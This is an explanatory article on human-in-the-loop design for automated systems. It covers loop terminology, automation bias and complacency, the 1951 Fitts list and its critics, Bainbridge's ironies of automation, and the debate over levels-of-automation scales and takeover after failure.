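# Human-in-the-loop design for automated systems: locating and assessing the human

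## What a human in the loop is and what automation does to the job

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in, or can alter, particular decisions of an automated system. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan after a program has marked it, a pilot flying with an autopilot, and a programmer who must approve a command before an AI coding agent runs it. Designers and legislators usually give people these roles because they expect a person to catch the machine's errors or believe that people and machines do better together than apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to three fields, and the person's job is very different in each. In aviation, the person is meant to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people label data and correct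 outputs so that the program improves.

### One clerk, four jobs

A clerk in a benefits office might work with a program that reads each application, compares it with tax records and recommends that the office approve or reject it. In the simplest arrangement, the clerk must press a button before any decision letter goes out, so the letters stop when she goes home. The office may find this slow and change the default so that the program's recommendation takes effect after ten minutes unless she vetoes it, which means letters go out even when she is away from her desk.

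A different office sends every letter immediately, and the clerk reviews a sample of files on Friday afternoon. She cannot stop any of those letters, but she can report a pattern of errors and have someone adjust the program. In another office, the clerk sets the income limits and the circumstances in which the program may not reject anyone. She revises both every few months but never sees a file.

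The usual names for these positions have long been used in the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how much a person is involved in firing them. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select a target and fire only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

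Carried over to the office, the clerk who must approve each case is in the loop and the clerk with the ten-minute veto is on it. The Friday reviewer and the rule-setter are harder to place. Neither can override a decision before it takes effect, which by the weapons definitions looks like being out of the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, count both as on the loop, one working after the fact and the other in advance, because each still corrects how the process runs. (They compare a required approval to a gate and a power to intervene to a switch.)

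The categories are also used inconsistently for weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is limited enough. It quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer on an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The operator has about half a second to overrule the system, and few operators choose to. The US Defense Department's directive instead uses "autonomous weapon system" for such weapons whether or not a person supervises them (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

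Researchers on automated driving give the same words another meaning. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) reports the discussions of a working group from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan, whose members found that they disagreed about what "the loop" was. They agreed to define it by physical control of the car and monitoring of the driving situation. A driver in the loop does both, a driver on the loop only monitors, and a driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even when physically controlling the car.

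Suppose a clerk must approve every case but presses the button without reading. She is in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, because nothing goes out without her approval, but out of it as Merat and colleagues define it, because she isn't paying attention to the cases. Both descriptions are correct, so an office that reports only that a clerk approves every case leaves out whether she reads them, which an applicant would also want to know.

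Other sources use the terms differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" only for systems in which the machine drives the decisions and a person steps in selectively. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the person decides and the machine only advises, so a clerk who decides every file herself would not be a human in the loop. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI add "human-in-command" to the two familiar terms. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the metaphor for most decision systems. They point out that a colleague who is kept in the loop receives information and does not normally have to act. In an engineer's control loop, instructions travel back to the machine. An office can therefore copy the clerk into every decision and truthfully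 say that she is in the loop, even if nothing she does will change an outcome.

The broad sense of the term works if whoever uses it also specifies what the person must, may and cannot do. Those details tend to change over a system's life. Almost all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected to move people onto the loop as confidence in the systems grew. One, speaking of the energy industry, proposed to "incrementally release the human". In the benefits office, this would mean moving from the button to the ten-minute veto.

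### What automation does to the work

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. The classic aid is the Fitts list of 1951, eleven statements on what each does better. The obvious allocation in the benefits office gives the program the dull work of reading and matching and leaves the judgement to the clerk. This changes the clerk's job, because she used to form her judgement while reading and matching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the work left to people after automation can be harder than the old job.

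The first change is from doing the work to monitoring it. The clerk used to read a payslip to work out an entitlement. Now the system shows her an answer, and she looks for the occasional wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be available, and she has to notice them and read them correctly. If the payslip is three screens away, its cues aren't available to her, and even if it is in plain view, she may not notice them.

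Attention also falls, because people have little reason to keep watching a machine that seldom errs. In the driving studies that Merat and colleagues reviewed, drivers looked less at the centre of the road and more at whatever else they were doing in the car as the level of automation rose.

Situation awareness is closely tied to attention. It means knowing what is happening in a system, why it matters and what is likely to happen next. These three parts can fail separately. For example, a driver may see every car around her but not notice that her own car has switched from one automated mode to another, and so be wrong about which driving tasks are hers.

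Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for cases where someone who has been supervising automation performs worse when they have to take over. In experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, pilots who had been left out of the control loop were slower to detect a change in how the controls behaved, and recovered from it less well, than pilots who had been flying by hand throughout. This finding may not apply to every other job. In 2018, Merat and colleagues thought a similar effect was likely in cars, but said concrete evidence was still missing and called for studies on real roads and over longer periods.

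Skill decay happens more slowly. People lose an ability because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. A clerk who has not calculated an entitlement by hand for two years may no longer notice an absurd figure, and a clerk who joined after the program arrived may never have learned to. Mitchell and colleagues find the newcomer's position especially worrying, and summarize the process as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence on users of current AI systems is uneven. Some of it is self-reported loss of concentration, and one result, weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, comes from a task quite unlike checking a machine's decisions. This evidence is a reason to test overseers' skills, but it does not yet establish how fast those skills decline.

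Finally, people trust the machine too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley's widely used terms for these are misuse, when people over-rely on automation, and disuse, when they neglect automation that would have helped them. A clerk who once saw the program reject a widow over a typing error may redo every file by hand from then on. She will catch the next such error, but she will also add her own mistakes to files the program had right.

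### Automation bias and complacency

Over-trust can take the form of complacency or automation bias. Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, including when the output is wrong. For example, a complacent clerk does not open the file, while a clerk with automation bias opens it, finds a payslip that contradicts the program's output, and decides that the payslip must be out of date.

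*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A clerk monitoring an automated system is at more risk if they also answer the telephone.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a breast screening study that illustrates automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI system's suggested category. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even those with long experience were affected. The evidence against the wrong suggestions was available to them in the images.

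Complacency and automation bias call for different remedies. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that handing control back to the operator at intervals is a known way to limit complacency. In the office, every tenth file might arrive without a recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest countering automation bias by having people record their own decision before they see the machine's. Putting more evidence on the screen may help a biased clerk but won't help a complacent one, who isn't reading what is already there. In practice the two problems overlap, and the 2010 review explains both through attention. Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many routine approval requests, which can affect even a clerk who began the morning fully intending to read the files.

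### Five questions about any human in the loop

Whether a person can do the job a system gives them depends on details that the term "human in the loop" leaves out. Five questions help identify those details.

1. Where is the person? The thing to establish is whether a decision takes effect without them and, if it does, whether they can reach it beforehand. A ten-minute veto and a half-second veto are the same position on paper.

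2. What are they there for? Human oversight in the strict sense aims to prevent or reduce harm, but an organisation may have other reasons for adding a person. Wilson and colleagues observe that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so that adding a clerk may remove a protection from the applicant. The stated purpose can also lose out to the working one. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching tax and benefit records, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

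3. What can they see and do in the time available? A clerk with 210 files in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each, before any telephone calls. She also needs the relevant documents, the authority to overrule the program and some assurance that using it will not harm her. Advisers in Polish job centres had the authority on paper between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted the unemployed into three groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads, thin training and unclear rules kept them from using it well, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

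4. How well do they perform when measured? Counting overrides is not enough, because a low count may mean a good program or an inattentive clerk. Suppose that 50 of the program's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the clerk overrides 40, half of them rightly. She has corrected 20 errors, missed 30 and made 20 new ones, and the office sends out 50 wrong letters, exactly as many as it would have sent without her. Only a check against the right answers would reveal this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes several such checks, among them planting known anomalies to see whether operators respond, auditing a fixed share of decisions (it gives 10% as an example) and periodically testing operators without the system's help. There is good reason to measure and not assume. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies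 in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination lost ground where the AI was the stronger partner and gained where it was not.

5. Who answers for failure? The clerk's name may be on the letter, while other people chose the program, set her quota and decided what her screen would show. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms whom Wilson and colleagues quote, warns that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. The EDPS checklist asks organisations to trace a failure to its underlying causes and not to look for a scapegoat, which in the benefits office would mean examining the quota and the screen before disciplining the clerk.

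## The 1951 list of what people and machines do better

The Fitts list comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), an 84-page report to the US Air Navigation Development Board. The board was planning new equipment for guiding aircraft and wanted to know what research on human operators would help. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists. They visited control centres, interviewed staff and surveyed sixty controllers. Most of the report deals with displays, voice communication and research methods, and the list is a short summary near the end of the third chapter.

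That chapter begins with four systems the board might build. Machines could control the traffic entirely, or control it while people watched. People could perform certain critical functions and leave the rest to semi-automatic machinery. Or people could stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them. Later researchers turned distinctions like these into numbered levels of automation. To help the board choose, the chapter lists eleven statements about what people or the machines of the day could do better, six in favour of people and five in favour of machines.

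| Better in 1951 | Ability | Reason or example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People recognise their own car in any light and from any angle. |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A person may try many solutions, a machine only those its designer planned. |
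| People | Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | People forget a lot, but they connect what they keep with what they already know. |
| People | Reasoning inductively | Scientists form new principles from masses of data, as Einstein did. |
| People | Exercising judgement | An experienced controller can handle a new emergency by drawing on similar ones. |
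| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took about 1.5 seconds to start levelling an aircraft by instruments. An autopilot would start much sooner. |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored. |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing their minds for the next task. |
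| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | A computer can examine every consequence of a set of rules, but people must supply the rules. |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | People attend to one problem at a time unless long practice has made the work automatic. |

### The list as a rule

Taken literally, the list becomes a rule that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and give the operator everything else. De Winter and Dodou (2011) set out this rule in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They defend the list but do not think designers should apply it this way.

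To follow the rule, a designer divides a job into functions and looks each one up in the list. When a controller is bringing aircraft in to land, for example, the machine calculates arrival times, because that is deduction. It also stores each aircraft's altitude until landing, then deletes the record, and sends every pilot the same weather report. The controller finds out why a pilot has stopped answering and makes room for an aircraft with smoke in the cabin.

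Each of these assignments looks sensible, but the procedure does not check whether the controller's remaining tasks make up a job that a person can do. She may have to find a gap for the aircraft with smoke in the cabin among arrivals she has not been handling. The rule also provides no way to assign a function that people and machines do equally well or equally badly.

Fitts and his co-authors presented the list cautiously. They wrote that people "appear to surpass present-day machines", and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They described some of their evidence as little better than informed opinion. For example, they thought people might cope with overload better than machines because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down in disasters, when people who knew the system believed human operators would have got some calls through. They asked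 for research to check this. They also said that a real choice between a person and a machine would have to consider cost, training, maintenance and how many years a person could stay in the job, none of which is in the list.

The report's firmest advice was about monitoring. People become bored and inattentive when they have little to do for long periods, and a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. The report therefore recommended that human tasks be active and interesting, and suggested that machines should monitor people. On the railways, staff already moved the trains while automatic equipment guarded against collisions. The report also warned that a pilot who relies too much on an autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

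The eleven statements alone include none of this. By 1962 Fitts himself had doubts about them. De Winter and Dodou report that he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Comparing people with machines

In 1963 a critic named Jordan accepted the facts in the various versions of the list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe a person's work in terms that fit both, such as speed, accuracy or force. An engineer can then use that description as a specification and usually build a machine that meets it better than a person does. Jordan thought that anyone comparable to a machine was replaceable by one, and that repeating the comparison for each function led designers to "design the man out of the system". He and later critics wanted designers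 to treat people and machines as complementary, each contributing something the other lacks.

The psychologist James Reason restated the problem in 1987 as a paradox. He argued that a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and that the remaining tasks need the ill-defined flexibility of a human being. The human column would then be a list of tasks that nobody has yet described exactly. Fitts had made a similar point in 1962, when he wrote that failing to build a machine as good as a person at some function only shows that psychologists do not yet understand how the person does it.

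De Winter and Dodou reply that the list avoids the paradox because it lists human abilities, such as judgement, that nobody can describe in mechanical terms. That was fair in 1951, but it makes the human column depend on how much engineers and psychologists know, which is close to Reason's complaint.

### The tasks that are left over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work left to operators after automation, mainly in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers the operator unreliable will automate as much as possible, but must leave the operator whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. In practice the operator usually watches the automatic system and steps in, or calls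 someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Stepping in takes skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and the work is harder than usual.

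The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no chance to do this. The first people to supervise an automated plant may do well only because they used to run it by hand, and newcomers lack that experience.

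Monitoring is difficult for a different reason. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), discussing Bainbridge's work, adds that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for.

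When a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person and can consider more factors, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether they seem acceptable, yet the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor had "been given an impossible task".

Her criticism of the Fitts list follows from these cases. The list divides tasks by whether people or machines do them better, but it doesn't address how the two will work together or how operators will maintain their skill and motivation. Motivation was a practical concern at one plant she knew of, where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

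Bainbridge did not oppose automation, but she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was unrealistic. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Later versions of the Fitts list counted the gradual decline of people's performance under strain as a human strength, but if a machine failed gradually, a fault could go unnoticed until it was too late. Operators of very reliable systems may need the most training because they rarely have to intervene.

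### Automation as a change in the work

Dekker and Woods (2002) took the title of *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* from the list's nickname, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that designers should stop asking which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and instead ask, "How do we make them get along together?" The first question rests on what critics call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest as it was. In their view, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the strengths and weaknesses a designer listed beforehand may no longer be the right ones.

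The 1951 report describes how new equipment changed a job in ways nobody planned. Controllers had recently received new boards for tracking flights. In most centres the assistant could not see from their position what the controller was doing, so they could help with less of the work and learned little about the controller's job. The report suggested that the aviation authority might soon have to open special schools to replace this training. Looking up the assistant's functions in the Fitts list would not have revealed the problem, because it concerned what one person learned by watching another.

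Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) tried to give designers something more positive in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*. Their "un-Fitts list" sets out what people and machines need from each other. Machines respond poorly to context and recognise only changes that fit their built-in categories. They adapt only within fixed goals, and they cannot take into account that their model of the world is part of the world. They need people to keep them suited to the context, keep them stable when conditions change, repair their categories and keep their model accurate. People can do all of this, but they build machines to help them stay informed, correct their perceptions, act on changing situations and apply their models of the world.

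For example, a collision-warning program might have categories for aeroplanes and helicopters but not for balloons. The un-Fitts list would prompt the designer to decide who will notice the balloon and who can change the program. Flach and Hoffman (2003) made a related complaint in *The Limitations of Limitations*, that researchers in their own field had picked the wrong human characteristics to call limitations. Even so, the un-Fitts list also compares people with machines, and its account of machines can go out of date as the original's did.

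### The case for keeping the list

People kept using the list despite the criticism. According to a 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite, the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. Odunlade used the list in *Designing for Humans* (2026) to discuss how to design products that factories can make reliably.

De Winter and Dodou explain this persistence by treating the list as a scientific theory and judging it on six criteria:

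- Plausibility: the list assumes that better performance is the main reason to automate, which they consider reasonable even though it omits motivation, learning and the organisation around the system.
- Explanatory adequacy: the eleven statements do not contradict one another, and they fit what psychologists knew about human abilities.
- Interpretability: designers can understand the list without special training.
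- Simplicity: the list needs no equations. One rival method needed a model of the driver's workload, based on age, speed and the curve of the road, just to time the messages a car displays.
- Descriptive adequacy: in real systems, machines usually collect data and handle routine control, while people diagnose problems and plan.
- Generalisability: the list covers physical and mental work, and, the authors say "more arguably", it still applied sixty years later.

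This defence supports the list only as a description of what designers do. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, as a theory, is meant to explain or predict allocation decisions, not to guide them. A theory can accurately predict bad decisions. If designers regularly automate routine work and leave operators to diagnose rare faults, the list describes the designers well, even if the operators are too out of practice to find the faults.

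De Winter and Dodou's reply to the critics is stronger. Engineers eventually have to decide what the machine will do, but theories about complementary people and machines give no guidance on whether to automate a particular function, and they are hard to test. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern, who answered Dekker and his colleagues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on function allocation, and Sheridan, who said that nobody had yet worked out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms.

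A recent experiment gives the list some support as a guide to such decisions. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a tool on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface, which required moving the tool to the right place and pressing with the right force. The Fitts list suggests that the person should guide the tool and the robot should supply the force. This arrangement led to less damage to sound areas, less frustration and less physical effort than the reverse, though it was no faster.

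However, neither way of sharing the work was faster or more accurate than the person working alone. The work went fastest when the robot did everything and the participant watched for errors the researchers had planted, but participants also felt least useful in this arrangement. The sessions were short and the task was simplified, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel about watching the robot for months.

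### One task in air traffic control

Fitts and his co-authors gave a basic safety rule as an example: a controller must never assign two aircraft to the same block of space. With 20 aircraft there are 190 pairs to compare (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and with 40 there are 780. The comparison is repetitive and deductive, involves many things at once, and relies on positions that soon go out of date, so four of the five machine statements apply. Applying the list leads to the clear and sensible conclusion that a machine should do the comparison. Asking how the controller and the machine can work together would not settle which of them should do it.

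The harder decision is what to do when two flight paths conflict. Suppose the designer adds a program that recommends which aircraft should turn, and the controller normally accepts its advice. In 1998 a panel of human-factors specialists, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, warned that controllers who came to rely on such advice might lose their skill at resolving conflicts. If the program fails, the aircraft cannot stop in the air while the controller catches up. She needs a clear picture of the traffic and recent practice, and the program has reduced both. This difficulty follows from Bainbridge's argument but not from the eleven statements.

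The 1951 report instead proposed that people keep making the assignments while a machine blocks any that would break the rule. The controller would then resolve conflicts every day, so she would stay in practice and know where the aircraft are. If the machine failed, she would continue the same work without the extra protection.

Dekker and Woods's objection still applies to this design. A controller who knows that the machine will catch her mistakes may check less carefully, or leave smaller gaps between aircraft. If the machine then failed, she could be in more danger of causing an accident than if she had never had it. A designer would have to test the system with working controllers to find out whether this happens.

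Both designs fit the list, because a machine compares the pairs in each. Choosing between them depends on what the controller does all day and what she can still do when the machine fails. The critics were right that function allocation leaves out both considerations, but their questions are easier to use once the designer has a proposed allocation to examine.

### What remains of the human column

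In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The respondents thought that machines now surpassed people at detection, perception and long-term memory, which the 1951 list had credited to people. They still considered people better at improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement. The survey recorded opinions in the mid-2010s and did not test what people or machines could do.

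The 1951 report said that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively. Machine-learning programs now work out general patterns from examples, which is close to what the report meant by induction. De Winter and Dodou acknowledged this in 2011, but still expected people to do the inductive reasoning and improvising in highly automated systems, partly because the early promises of artificial intelligence had not come true. That expectation is out of date in 2026. AI systems form hypotheses from data, change their approach when a method fails and assess cases for which nobody has written a rule. They do some of these tasks better than others, so a designer has to test the particular system on the particular task.

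Machine learning also weakens Reason's paradox, which rests on the assumption that people must describe a task exactly before a machine can do it. Engineers can now train a program to recognise a tumour even if no radiologist can fully explain how to do so, which means a task that is hard to describe can still be easy to automate. If nobody can explain how the program reached its answer, the person checking it faces a problem much like the one Bainbridge described.

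The survey that Wilson and colleagues cited suggests that adding a person to a stronger AI can also make the result worse. Some legal scholars use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that a combined system gets the best of both.

A designer who followed the Fitts list literally would remove the person from any task the AI does better. Bainbridge pointed out that people also stay in automated systems because automating some operations may cost more than it is worth, and because the public may not accept a high-risk system without a person in it. If public acceptance is the reason, the designer cannot determine what that person should be able to do by comparing human and machine abilities.

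## The ten-level scale of automation

The Fitts list gives each task to a person or a machine, but a computer can also do part of a task, such as suggesting an action for a person to approve. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked such arrangements on a scale of ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. They were studying how people could operate underwater vehicles from a distance. No robot of the time could do the work alone, so they favoured giving operators modest help from a computer while the operators continued to plan and make decisions.

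Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworded the levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and most later work uses their version. The table applies it to an imaginary hospital program that controls a patient's insulin pump.

| Level | What the computer does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse works out the insulin rate and sets the pump. |
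| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every rate the hospital permits. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three rates. |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests 2 units an hour, and the nurse sets the pump. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The pump changes to 2 units an hour when the nurse presses "accept". |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump changes after five minutes unless the nurse presses "stop". |
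| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump changes and a message appears. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The nurse finds out if she opens the log. |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | A message appears only if the program rates the change as important. |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The nurse gets no messages and has no controls. |

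At levels 2 to 4, the system only gives advice. From level 6 upwards, it changes the pump's settings even if the nurse does nothing. As Baum and Laux point out, the step from level 5 to level 6 therefore changes her role from approving changes to vetoing them. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what she learns afterwards.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) because a single number doesn't show what the computer does before anyone reaches a decision. Each stage can have its own level, but the ten descriptions are about choosing and acting, so they fit the first two stages only loosely.

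On one ward, a sensor measures the patient's glucose every five minutes and sends each reading to the screen without anyone asking, so acquiring information is at about level 7. A program forecasts the patient's glucose for the next hour, and the nurse can use the forecast or make her own, so analysis is at about level 4. She works out the insulin rate without help, so choosing the rate is at level 1. After she enters the rate, the pump delivers the insulin and displays the running total, so carrying out the decision is at about level 7.

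A second ward has the same sensor, forecast and pump, but its program also proposes the rate, and the nurse presses "accept". The choosing stage has moved from level 1 to level 5, and the other stages are unchanged.

A designer following Parasuraman and colleagues would choose between the two wards' designs by first checking how each affects the nurses' mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer would then consider how reliable the program is, how much harm a wrong decision could do, and how easily the program fits with the hospital's other systems.

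A designer can combine reliability and harm by multiplying the harm of a failure by its probability. Suppose that each automated change saves a nurse four minutes, that the program goes wrong once in 1,000 changes, and that an error does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes. The expected harm is one minute per change, so the hospital has a net gain of three. But if nurses who no longer choose the rates take longer to notice an error, and the harm rises to 6,000 minutes, the expected harm is six minutes and the hospital has a net loss of two, even though the program is as reliable as before. The result depends on how well people take over when automation fails, and a designer needs evidence to estimate that.

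### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on this question. Participants chose routes for car journeys under five levels of automation. At the lowest level they had no help. At the next three, an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, gave advice, acted with their approval, or acted unless they objected. At the highest level the program chose alone. The program then failed, and participants had to choose by themselves.

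After the failure, participants generally made decisions more slowly where the program had been doing more. Their situation awareness was also lower, although they rated their workload about the same throughout. They had noticed the facts on the screen but understood less of what those facts meant for the route. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the program's solution.

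Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey included this experiment in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage, automated a later stage, or automated more stages. This rule ranks the second ward above the first. It cannot rank a ward with elaborate forecasts and no suggested rate against one with crude forecasts and a suggested rate, but none of the 18 studies made such a comparison.

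They ranked the conditions within each study twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, giving tied ranks to results that did not differ significantly. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from +1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order), and averaged the figures across studies.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
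| Performance after people take over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, but also with worse performance when people had to take over and with poorer situation awareness. The drop in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

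The averages combine results that often disagree. Takeover got worse with more automation in five of the nine studies, showed no clear relation in three and improved in one. Two studies found that more automation improved situation awareness, and two found that it increased workload. The method also gives a statistically significant difference the same weight whether it is small or large, so designers cannot use it to predict how many seconds or errors to expect.

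### From analysing information to choosing an action

The 2014 team separately analysed six studies in which the more automated system went beyond analysing information and chose an action. In those studies, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with takeover after a failure. Only two of the six studies measured takeover, so the second figure is a good reason for further experiments but a weak basis for a rule.

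Their explanation is plausible, though. People understand and remember a solution better when they produce it themselves. A nurse choosing the insulin rate must ask why the patient's glucose is falling, whether he has eaten and what other drugs he is taking. If the program proposes a rate, she can press "accept" without asking any of this. When the program breaks down, the nurse on the second ward may be out of practice at choosing rates, unlike her colleague on the first.

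The meta-analysis gave little support for a medium level of automation as a general solution, because each increase in automation seemed to make takeovers somewhat worse. Some designers had hoped a medium level would avoid the problem, partly because of Endsley and Kiris's results. The meta-analysis recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would be serious.

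### The dispute over realistic work

Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results applied to experienced operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported a test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of licensed operators worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system, by hand and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve stuck open.

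Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what was predicted. Workload did not fall, and the crews dealt with the stuck valve about equally well in every condition.

They also reanalysed several other nuclear simulator studies, which gave the lumberjack effect little support either. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance under failure. The participants, mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. Experts searched the records for moments when the crews had lost track of events, but the expected decline in performance did not appear.

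An older study raised a more basic difficulty with classifying a plant's automation as high or low. Three specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios into these two groups. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting by using logs to measure how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices had acted. The measures disagreed with one another and with the specialists, and almost any classification was possible. A modern plant has hundreds of automatic devices, and an operator may be doing one device's work by hand while the rest run normally.

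Airlines had similar trouble. A 2013 report on the use of flight-management systems, cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that several airlines had written policies around a simple ladder of levels and later abandoned it. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in whatever combination suits the flight. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

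David Kaber, who has run many experiments on levels of automation, agreed that the predictions were imprecise. He wanted finer-grained models and thought designers should keep using the levels until they had something better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a lack of alternatives does not make poor predictions safe to use. They also doubted that anyone would ever collect enough data for finer models, quoting an engineer who wrote in 1985 that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will". They preferred to study prototypes in realistic settings and ask questions that levels do not cover, such as whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation.

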